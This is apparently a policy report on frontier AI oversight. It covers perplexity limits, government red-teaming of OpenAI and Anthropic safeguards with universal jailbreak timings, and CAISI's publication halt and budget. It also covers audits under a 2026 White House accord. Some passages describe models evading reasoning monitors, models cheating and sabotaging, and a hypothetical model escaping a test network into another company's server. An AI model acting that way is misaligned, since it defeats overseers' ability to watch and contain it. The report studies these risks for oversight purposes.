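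Other evidence supports the first objection but suggests that a limit would still have some effect. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that also held for closed models, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a limit could roughly halve the speed of progress at most.

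In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) favoured a limit on balance, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. They were concerned that companies could game the measure. In their extreme example, a model that never expects the letter "Z" has infinite perplexity, since it gives some real words a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They thought competent auditors would catch crude tricks like this but might struggle with subtler ones. They also warned that companies could keep discovering better training methods during a pause and then advance very quickly once it ended.

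Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal and wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would track a model's ability after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work within companies to check the figures.

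Government testers could help outsiders compare the loss of different companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of text, and they point out that Pachocki named nobody to judge whether a company had kept to a limit. AISI or CAISI could keep such a text secret, as they already do with test questions, and measure loss on it if companies gave them access to models straight after pretraining. That measurement would not show whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, so a company would still need the slower tests to apply the thresholds in its policy.

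## How government testers find weaknesses in safeguards and companies fix them

A company that releases a model with dangerous abilities relies on its safeguards, so someone has to test how hard they are to defeat. AISI and CAISI do this by attacking the safeguards with the company's permission. They have found many weaknesses that the companies then repaired. These repairs make products safer, but they rarely change what a company's policy requires.

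### The cycle of attack and repair

The testers form a red team, a group that acts as an attacker. They mainly look for universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. A method that works on only one question is less useful to a criminal, who would probably need the model's help with dozens of steps.

The work usually goes through four stages:

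1. The company gives the testers a version of the model and its safeguards, along with examples of requests that the safeguards should block. The testers attack and record how many requests get through, how long the attack took to develop, and whether the answers are still accurate.

2. The testers report what they found to the company in private, so that criminals cannot use it.

3. The company reproduces the attack and chooses a repair. It might retrain a filter, correct a setting, change how it bans accounts or redesign the whole system.

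4. The testers try again with both the old attack and new ones. Without this stage, the company may have blocked one attack and left the underlying weakness in place.

In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described how companies respond when testers find a weakness: "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

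### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025

The companies published accounts of the two best documented cases on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

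CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Safeguards against biological misuse took longer to improve because there was no single fault to correct. AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement against users and the training of its classifiers.

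AISI judged the full system to be substantially stronger by the end. Developing a universal jailbreak then required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI and let it read the safety monitors' reasoning, so some weaknesses AISI found would have been much harder for a real attacker to find.

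Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's classifiers, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually. It restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same kind.

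These accounts are good evidence that government testing led to fixes, since the companies describe specific findings and what they changed in response. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the products became, because neither company published measurements of the attacks from before and after the fixes, and both chose which examples to report.

### How long safeguards last against experts

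In its December 2025 trends report, AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological requests on one of them. The other required a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

This was real progress, but only on two unnamed models and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. Basic attacks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and even well-defended models were often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology.

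More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. That is encouraging for policy, because companies can promise to make that effort.

In an April 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI for retesting had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

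Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing. Before launching the model, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

| Model | Requests tested | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
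| Unnamed model, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The 2026 figures do not show that safeguards have stopped improving, because cyber requests are harder to police than biological ones. Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software flaws, so a company that blocks all of those questions will lose legitimate customers. AISI's testers also had more access than an attacker would.

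Attackers may also come to need less expert time. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. Companies can use automation to find weaknesses too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after further repairs.

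Some weaknesses are harder to patch because they come from the model's abilities. In September 2026, AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its reasoning might be able to hide its intentions. AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

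### Why a repair is not a stronger policy

A company can fix many flaws in its products without changing its safety policy, which determines what it must do for the next product. When OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent in a day, its customers became safer, but the company took on no new obligation to invite CAISI back, fix the next flaw as quickly, or delay a release until that flaw was fixed.

GPT-5.6 shows the difference most clearly. OpenAI decided that its safeguards met its framework's standard, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even though AISI had broken them in every round of testing and expected to do so again. Its reasons included account monitoring, extra layers of filtering and limits on who could use the most sensitive abilities. But the standard is loose enough that OpenAI could have made the same decision if AISI's results had been much better or much worse.

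Testing can still influence policy indirectly. Anthropic credits the two institutes with advice on what evidence it needed, how to monitor models in use and how to respond quickly to problems. That advice could carry over to later models, although Anthropic does not link it to any change in the wording of its policy. AISI has also published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse and an example safety case based on such evaluations. Any company could write both into its policy.

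### Turning a measurement into a rule

A company could use AISI's measurements to set a minimum standard. For example, it might commit in its policy not to release a model past its biological threshold until independent experts have spent 40 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If they found one, the company would have to repair the safeguards and restart the 40 hours.

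Such a rule would have to settle several details in advance:

- The policy would need to define success, for example as accurate answers to at least 80% of a secret set of requests. Otherwise the company and the testers could disagree about whether an attack counted.

- It would need to say what access the testers have. Forty hours with the safety monitor's reasoning on display is a much harder test than 40 hours as an ordinary customer.

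- The testers would have to attack the version that customers will use. GPT-5.5 would have failed a cyber version of this rule twice, because the safeguards fell in six hours and AISI could not check the repaired version.

- The policy would need to count automated attacks, perhaps by setting a computing budget as well as a number of hours.

Luck also affects whether safeguards pass a 40-hour test. If testers are equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour and take *T* hours on average, the chance that they find nothing in 40 hours is *e* raised to the power of −40/*T*. Safeguards that last only 20 hours on average would pass about 14% of the time. A company that made five ineffective repairs and repeated the test after each would have about an even chance of passing at least once. To be 95% confident that safeguards last at least 40 hours on average, testers would need to search for about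 120 hours without finding a jailbreak.

Real testers learn as they go, so these figures are only a guide. But the figures show why a policy should limit retests or require a longer test after each failure.

The leading companies' policies describe the goal in words rather than numbers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wanted an attacker to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, but did not say how much. xAI promised to "continually evaluate and improve robustness". For this, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 10% on proof that its safeguards were sufficient. The graders wanted xAI to explain in advance why its safeguards would be strong enough.

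Anthropic's policy comes closer to a measurable rule because it uses the company's first classifiers as a baseline. A government laboratory could measure how long it takes to break those classifiers and the new ones. However, attacks improve, so new safeguards that only match the first classifiers may not last as long against today's attackers as the first ones did against earlier attackers.

Companies can reasonably object to a rule that safeguards must withstand expert attack for a fixed number of hours. If experts can eventually break every system, such a rule could keep useful models off the market while adding little protection against ordinary criminals, who have less skill and risk being banned. A company could address this by setting different time requirements for different dangers, with the longest for biological weapons. It could also count a successful attack as a safeguard failure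 only if account monitoring would not have caught the attacker first.

Another approach is to specify the defences themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, proposes a minimum standard of defences that developers already use. Outsiders could check whether a company has these defences more easily than they could repeat a 40-hour attack, but a company might install them all and still configure them badly.

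### What companies publicise and what they leave out

Publicising a fix can help a company's business as well as its credibility. OpenAI wrote that stronger safeguards increase AI adoption. It can present a government laboratory as a partner even if the laboratory never certified the product. When OpenAI launched Astra, it cited internal and external testing to support its claim that the model was "significantly more robust" than its predecessors.

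Publicity also gives other companies a reason to let testers in, and it can teach them what to look for. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unflattering results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

The public still sees only a small part of this work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report because the full version contains details that could help attackers.

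Even so, a company could safely publish how many serious weaknesses the testers reported, how many it had repaired by launch, and how many of those repairs the testers had checked. Without those totals, a reader who learns that a company fixed two flaws in a day cannot tell whether it left others open for months.

Readers can also overestimate what a good result shows. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, AISI's red-team lead warned that a model may look robust in its system card because the company has defended it against a few kinds of misuse, while it remains easy to jailbreak for other requests. He said his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some providers and about five hours for others.

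Different testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Earlier that summer, AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. Both results for GPT-5.6 could be right, because OpenAI had made repairs between the tests and AISI had seen far more of the system's inner workings.

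The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had limited access or resources. The same caution applies to repaired safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its private testers had found and verified. This shows that the repairs worked against known attacks, but criminals would look for new ones.

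## Who sees the results, and how independent the government testers are

OpenAI and Anthropic fixed flaws in their safeguards in 2025 after government testers reported to them privately, so a company doesn't need publicity to fix a flaw. Publication lets outsiders reward or punish a company for how it responds, but only if the testers are free to publish. Since June 2026, American testers have been less free to do so than British ones.

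### How publication puts pressure on a company

Car safety shows how this can work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes how the US road-safety agency runs cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the results with the public and sets national standards. Buyers can compare cars by name, and a manufacturer whose car does badly may lose sales. AI models are harder to rate this way because a company can change a model's safeguards the week after the test.

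Each group of readers also needs something different from a report:

- Customers need the name and version of the model, and a result that bears on how they would use it. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, argued that CAISI's published findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

- Investors need to see how a result could affect sales or a launch date. CAISI (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that the model's developer, Z.ai, was listed in Hong Kong and worth about $65 billion, so plenty of people had money riding on the model's reputation.

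- Journalists need a finding they can explain in a sentence, with enough detail behind it to check.

- Legislators need an official finding that they can put to a minister or a company. In August 2026, Khanna (2026) quoted a government finding that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and asked the commerce secretary what he would do about it.

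- Rivals need results from the same test under the same conditions. A company with stronger safeguards can then advertise them, and the others have a reason to catch up.

None of these readers can tell from a score alone whether a company followed its safety policy. They would also need to know which threshold the result relates to and what the company did next. A government report could identify the threshold, but usually only the company can say what it did.

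A high score can even be good publicity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found OpenAI's model to be among the best it had tested on cyber tasks. A business looking for flaws in its own software could take that as a recommendation. Results on safeguards probably put more pressure on a company, since few legitimate customers want a model that criminals can easily misuse.

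### Named, pooled and private reports

The most complete reports name the model and give its scores and the methods behind them. CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 covers the model's abilities, security and safeguards. AISI also publishes results for named models from both American and Chinese companies, usually in shorter form. In July 2026, for example, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks.

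A pooled report combines results from several companies without saying which company's model did what. The main example is AISI's December 2025 trends report. AISI wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and most of the report's charts show the best score achieved by each date. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists transparency, public understanding and responsible debate as the reasons for publishing, and a pooled report can serve all three. A legislator can learn from it that cyber abilities are improving quickly, but no particular company has to account for that finding.

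Some reports name some models but not others. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly published a test of Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The text gives only a group average for the leading American models, which was step 28.5. Two models could produce that average by reaching steps 29 and 28, or 32 and 25. In the second case, one model would have finished the attack every time, and readers would not know which company made it. The report also mentions two unnamed closed models, one of which finished the attack in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. A determined reader could guess which models these were, because AISI had already named Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as models that could complete one of its simulated attacks.

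Private reports go to the company and to other parts of government. A company may show testers more if it knows they won't publish what they see. The company then decides what the public learns, often through its system card. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings on terms that kept them out of the cards.

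| | Named public reports | Pooled results | Private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber, sabotage and cheating results for American models; cyber results for Chinese ones | Trends report of December 2025 | Detailed findings about safeguards |
| CAISI | Reports on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | American models in the text of the Kimi K3 report | Recent tests of American models |

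### Why CAISI's public reports are about Chinese models

CAISI has regularly published evaluations of Chinese models. It evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release that November. In spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It later published reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

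These reports are easier to publish because anyone can download the models, so CAISI doesn't risk losing access if the developer dislikes the result. The reports are also politically convenient. When the first DeepSeek report came out, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates".

That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI has also published findings that fit the slogan less well. It wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking signalled growing depth in China's AI industry, and that Kimi K3 had completed the whole simulated attack once. But the reports do little for company safety policies, because developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai had published no policies that readers could hold them to. CAISI publishes much less about models from the leading American companies, which have published policies.

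### How the American reports stopped

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director of CAISI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing hiring formalities. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Fall had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk.

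In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the halt on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing its findings within government.

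Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". CAISI released its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, so the pause evidently did not cover Chinese models. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that Fall was resigning after three months in the job. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

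Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August asking why CAISI had lost both directors and why the administration had blocked its reports. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat government propaganda and censor answers, but Khanna said the latest published reports left this out. He asked for a reply by 1 September.

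In October the dispute turned to who managed CAISI's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House had a part in running it before the June instruction. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

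CAISI has continued to publish some research, so the Associated Press's statement that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST lists three reports on Chinese models since June, the October guidance on AI incidents, and a draft on how to measure the help that AI gives people, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The pause may also have changed less than the headlines suggested, because CAISI seems to have published little on American models for some time before officials told it to stop. Its last public reports devoted to those models appear to be the joint tests with AISI from 2024.

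### The case for secrecy and for moving closer to the White House

The Journal reported that the pause came from the administration's growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report might show a foreign intelligence service which American model is most worth stealing, or show criminals which safeguard is weakest. Budd wanted more publication but agreed that theft by adversaries was a serious risk.

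These worries are a weaker reason to hide overall results than to hide test methods or unrepaired flaws, partly because AISI publishes similar results. A foreign service that wants to know whether Mythos is good at hacking can read the British reports. CAISI also said publicly that Kimi K3 would assist with cyberattacks, four days before the model was due to become publicly downloadable.

Months after an American model goes on sale, the public still learns nothing about it from CAISI. An official could reply that an unreleased American model is different because the company showed it to the government in confidence, but that would justify waiting only until the model is on sale.

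The argument for bringing CAISI closer to the White House is that it would gain influence. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made. The export-control case supports this argument. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government forced it offline, but its findings had little effect on the decision. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the change could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

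Critics fear that officials could alter or play down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) likewise lists the administration's openness to outside interests among the reasons to distrust its oversight of AI. Officials could also interfere to hurt a company the White House dislikes, as the reported reason for removing Burns suggests. As long as CAISI's results on American models stay private, outsiders have almost no way to find out whether either kind of interference has happened.

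The choice of managers adds to the concern. Cairncross helped stop the reports, and his office withheld the documents on the unpublished testing framework despite a September agreement with the group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

AISI shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. So whom the testers report to may matter less than who can stop a report. In Washington, the same people now seem to oversee the testers and have the power to stop their reports.

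### Money and staff

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It estimates AISI's funding at almost six times that $15 million. Together, the two comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

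AISI also has more than three times as many staff and up to twice as much money per person. The extra money could pay for laboratory trials, human baselines and computing. Expertise is less of a problem for CAISI, since Transformer describes its technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington.

OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, about a seventh of what Congress gives CAISI in a year. CAISI can't repeat work like that for every major model, so it has to rely on some of the companies' own results or on computing they provide.

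A small budget also limits testers' independence, because if they cannot afford to check a company's claim, they have to take its word or leave the question open. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is some evidence that it values the testing, although a well-funded CAISI would also make OpenAI's good results more persuasive.

### Independence from the companies

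Government testing bodies need staff who know how frontier models work, and most people who do have worked at the companies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. Someone with that background knows where a company might have cut corners, but may also have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to return. The usual remedies are to make staff sell their shares, keep them off tests of a recent employer's models, and make them wait before taking a job with a company they tested.

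Excluding people from industry would remove these conflicts, but it would also remove much of the expertise. Another difficulty is that officials may object to one company rather than to industry ties in general. That is what happened if the White House did reject Burns because of his time at Anthropic, since Christiano kept his post.

All the funding that Transformer lists for CAISI is public money. Companies have supported some of AISI's wider work. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of the Alignment Project, AISI's research grant programme, when it began in 2025, and Amazon's contribution included cloud computing credits. That support goes to outside researchers, not the teams that test models, so the conflict of interest is weaker than if a company paid for its own evaluation. But a funder's views could still affect which questions researchers study.

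Government testers depend on companies mainly for access to models, and a company embarrassed by a published result could withhold its next model. AISI's experience suggests that testers can withstand this pressure. It has published unflattering findings about models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including cheating and willingness to continue sabotage, and both companies have kept working with it. But outsiders cannot see whether AISI softened or left out any findings.

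### What protects each body

CAISI has little legal protection because no law sets out its responsibilities, although some members of Congress have proposed one. Lutnick gave it its current role in 2025 through the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and a later secretary could change that role in the same way. Its director also has little protection, as Burns's removal shows. The main outside checks are questions from Congress, Congress's control of the budget, and freedom-of-information lawsuits, but none of these had restored the reports by early November.

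AISI also began as a government initiative without a founding law, so a future minister could cut its budget or tell it to publish less. Its main protection is that journalists and researchers would notice if its findings suddenly disappeared, because it publishes often and names American models, and companies include its findings in their own system cards.

The EU AI Office is better protected from the companies, because developers cannot lawfully end its access over results they dislike. But the office is part of the European Commission, so it is not independent of politicians either.

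The way testers design and publish their work offers some protection against interference. For one part of the Kimi K3 report, CAISI and AISI used a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, so other researchers could run the same test and compare their scores. Joint testing also helps, because an official in one country who wanted to change a result would have to persuade the other country's testers to agree.

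## Internal controls and outside auditors under the White House Accord

Government testers study what a model can do, but they rarely see whether staff followed the company's own rules while building it. Six American companies promised to let outside auditors check this when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is a voluntary agreement with President Trump on how companies should control their frontier models and who should check the controls.

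The Accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays press reports that Meta's chief executive had the idea and circulated the draft. An industry draft may have made it easier for six competitors to sign within a week, and may also help explain why the Accord has no penalties.

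Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. The auditors could still add something, since outsiders have checked very little of what companies do under their safety policies.

### One failure and four layers of checks

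Suppose a company tests a new model's hacking skills on a closed network. Its rules forbid internet connections during such tests, and a monitoring program is supposed to alert staff if the model reaches an outside system. An engineer opens a connection to download software and forgets to close it. The model finds the connection and breaks into another company's server. No alert goes off because nobody set the program to watch that part of the network.

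Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord's four layers, which would deal with the failure like this:

1. **Internal controls.** The company must monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. In this case both the rule and the alarm have failed, and the company doesn't know it yet.

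2. **An internal team that checks the controls.** The team might stage a harmless escape every month to see whether the alarm works. This time it doesn't. The team finds the gap in the monitoring, then the open connection, and finally the real break-in. After engineers make repairs, the team stages another escape to test them.

3. **An external auditor.** The auditor has to find out whether this was a single mistake. Suppose the company ran 200 such tests in six months and three of them had an open connection. If the auditor examines 25 tests chosen at random, the chance of finding even one of the three is about 33%. With 100 tests it is about 88%. The auditor could also search the records of all 200 by computer, if the company allows it.

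4. **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find. If the auditor found three open connections and the internal team had reported one, the committee should ask why. It could stop further hacking tests until it has an answer.

An internal team would be new for some companies. SaferAI gave seven of the twelve published safety policies 0% on involving internal auditors. Only six of the twelve companies have not signed the Accord, so at least one signatory's policy included nothing about internal auditors.

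The four layers work less well when a company has misjudged which controls it needs. OpenAI made this mistake by not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A team that checked only whether existing monitors worked might have found nothing wrong.

### The deadlines and what they leave open

The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

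| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

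The order of these steps is awkward. The deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the standards they might check. The board committees could also hold their first reviews before the auditors have found anything, because audits have no completion deadline.

The companies have not promised to publish the results either. The roadmap is the only item in the table that they must announce, so a company could show a damning audit to its board and no one else without breaking any of these commitments.

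Nobody outside the companies is clearly responsible for checking that they comply. In September, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, comes closest to this. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* leaves the review of compliance to each company's own board committee. CAISI has the technical expertise to check the companies' work, but little money and limited freedom to publish.

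The task force can at least call the companies back in January and ask whether they have hired auditors. It would find it harder to judge whether the auditors are any good. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signing came with no enforcement mechanism.

An earlier White House agreement had similar gaps. When seven companies made safety pledges to the Biden administration in 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

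### How an audit differs from a government evaluation

An audit asks whether a company does what it says. An evaluation asks what the model does.

| | Audit | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records, settings, approvals and interviews with staff | The model's answers and actions in tests |
| Compared with | A written rule or standard | A set of tasks, a human baseline or an attack |
| Typical finding | Monitoring was off in 3 of 200 tests | The model completed half of the hacking tasks |
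| What it can miss | A rule that is too weak | A company that ignores the result |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows why both are useful. AISI broke the model's safeguards but could not verify the repairs because the version it received for retesting was set up incorrectly. An auditor could have asked who was supposed to check the setup, and whether anyone approved the launch knowing that the repairs had not been verified. Answering those questions requires access to staff and records, while AISI's testers mostly have access to models.

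Mascellino reports that the Accord calls for an external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are working. A company could therefore have accountants check its approval forms or hackers test its models, without doing both.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in how companies meet this commitment. She points to a product from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC that combines an examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. That would improve on a yearly review of documents, but leading developers sometimes release several models in a quarter.

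### Whether auditors will check the published policies

All six signatories have a published frontier safety policy (Google's comes from Google DeepMind), so an auditor could check whether each company follows its own policy. The commitments announced so far do not clearly require such a check. The board committees are to review compliance with the Accord, and the auditors are to "monitor model safety", a phrase that could cover many different tasks.

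The minimum standards due in January may matter more in practice. Each company will have its own internal standards, and none has promised to publish them. If those standards cover only network access and monitoring, an auditor could find a company fully compliant even if it ignored its policy's promise to test for biological risks before release.

Audits would work well for some of the policies' promises. Anthropic has committed to a Risk Report every three to six months, and an auditor can check the dates. An auditor could also find out whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed a model before launch, and whether executives overruled its advice. But OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm gives an auditor little to measure. The auditor could confirm that the right people signed a written justification, but not that the remaining risk was small enough.

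Checking policies in this way could improve them, because staff who expect an auditor to ask for evidence have a reason to write down exactly what they will do. But a company that fears failing an audit can delete a promise it might not meet, and nothing in the December commitments would stop it. Auditors could make deletions more noticeable by reporting every change to the policy since their last visit.

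Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the procedures in its policy. The other signatories could do the same under the Accord by adding one sentence to their minimum standards that commits them to follow their published policies and to let the auditor check that they do.

### Why it matters who hires the auditor

Nothing announced so far stops a company from choosing its auditor, agreeing on the fee, deciding what the auditor may examine and hiring someone else the following year. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the contract. The pressure to soften findings would be unusually strong because there are only six signatories, and a small firm that specialised in frontier AI might depend on one of them for much of its income.

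An auditor can help its client without lying. Desai describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, does its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers may then take as an endorsement of the whole system. The firm may also have helped design the controls it is now judging, in which case a bad report would mean criticising its own work.

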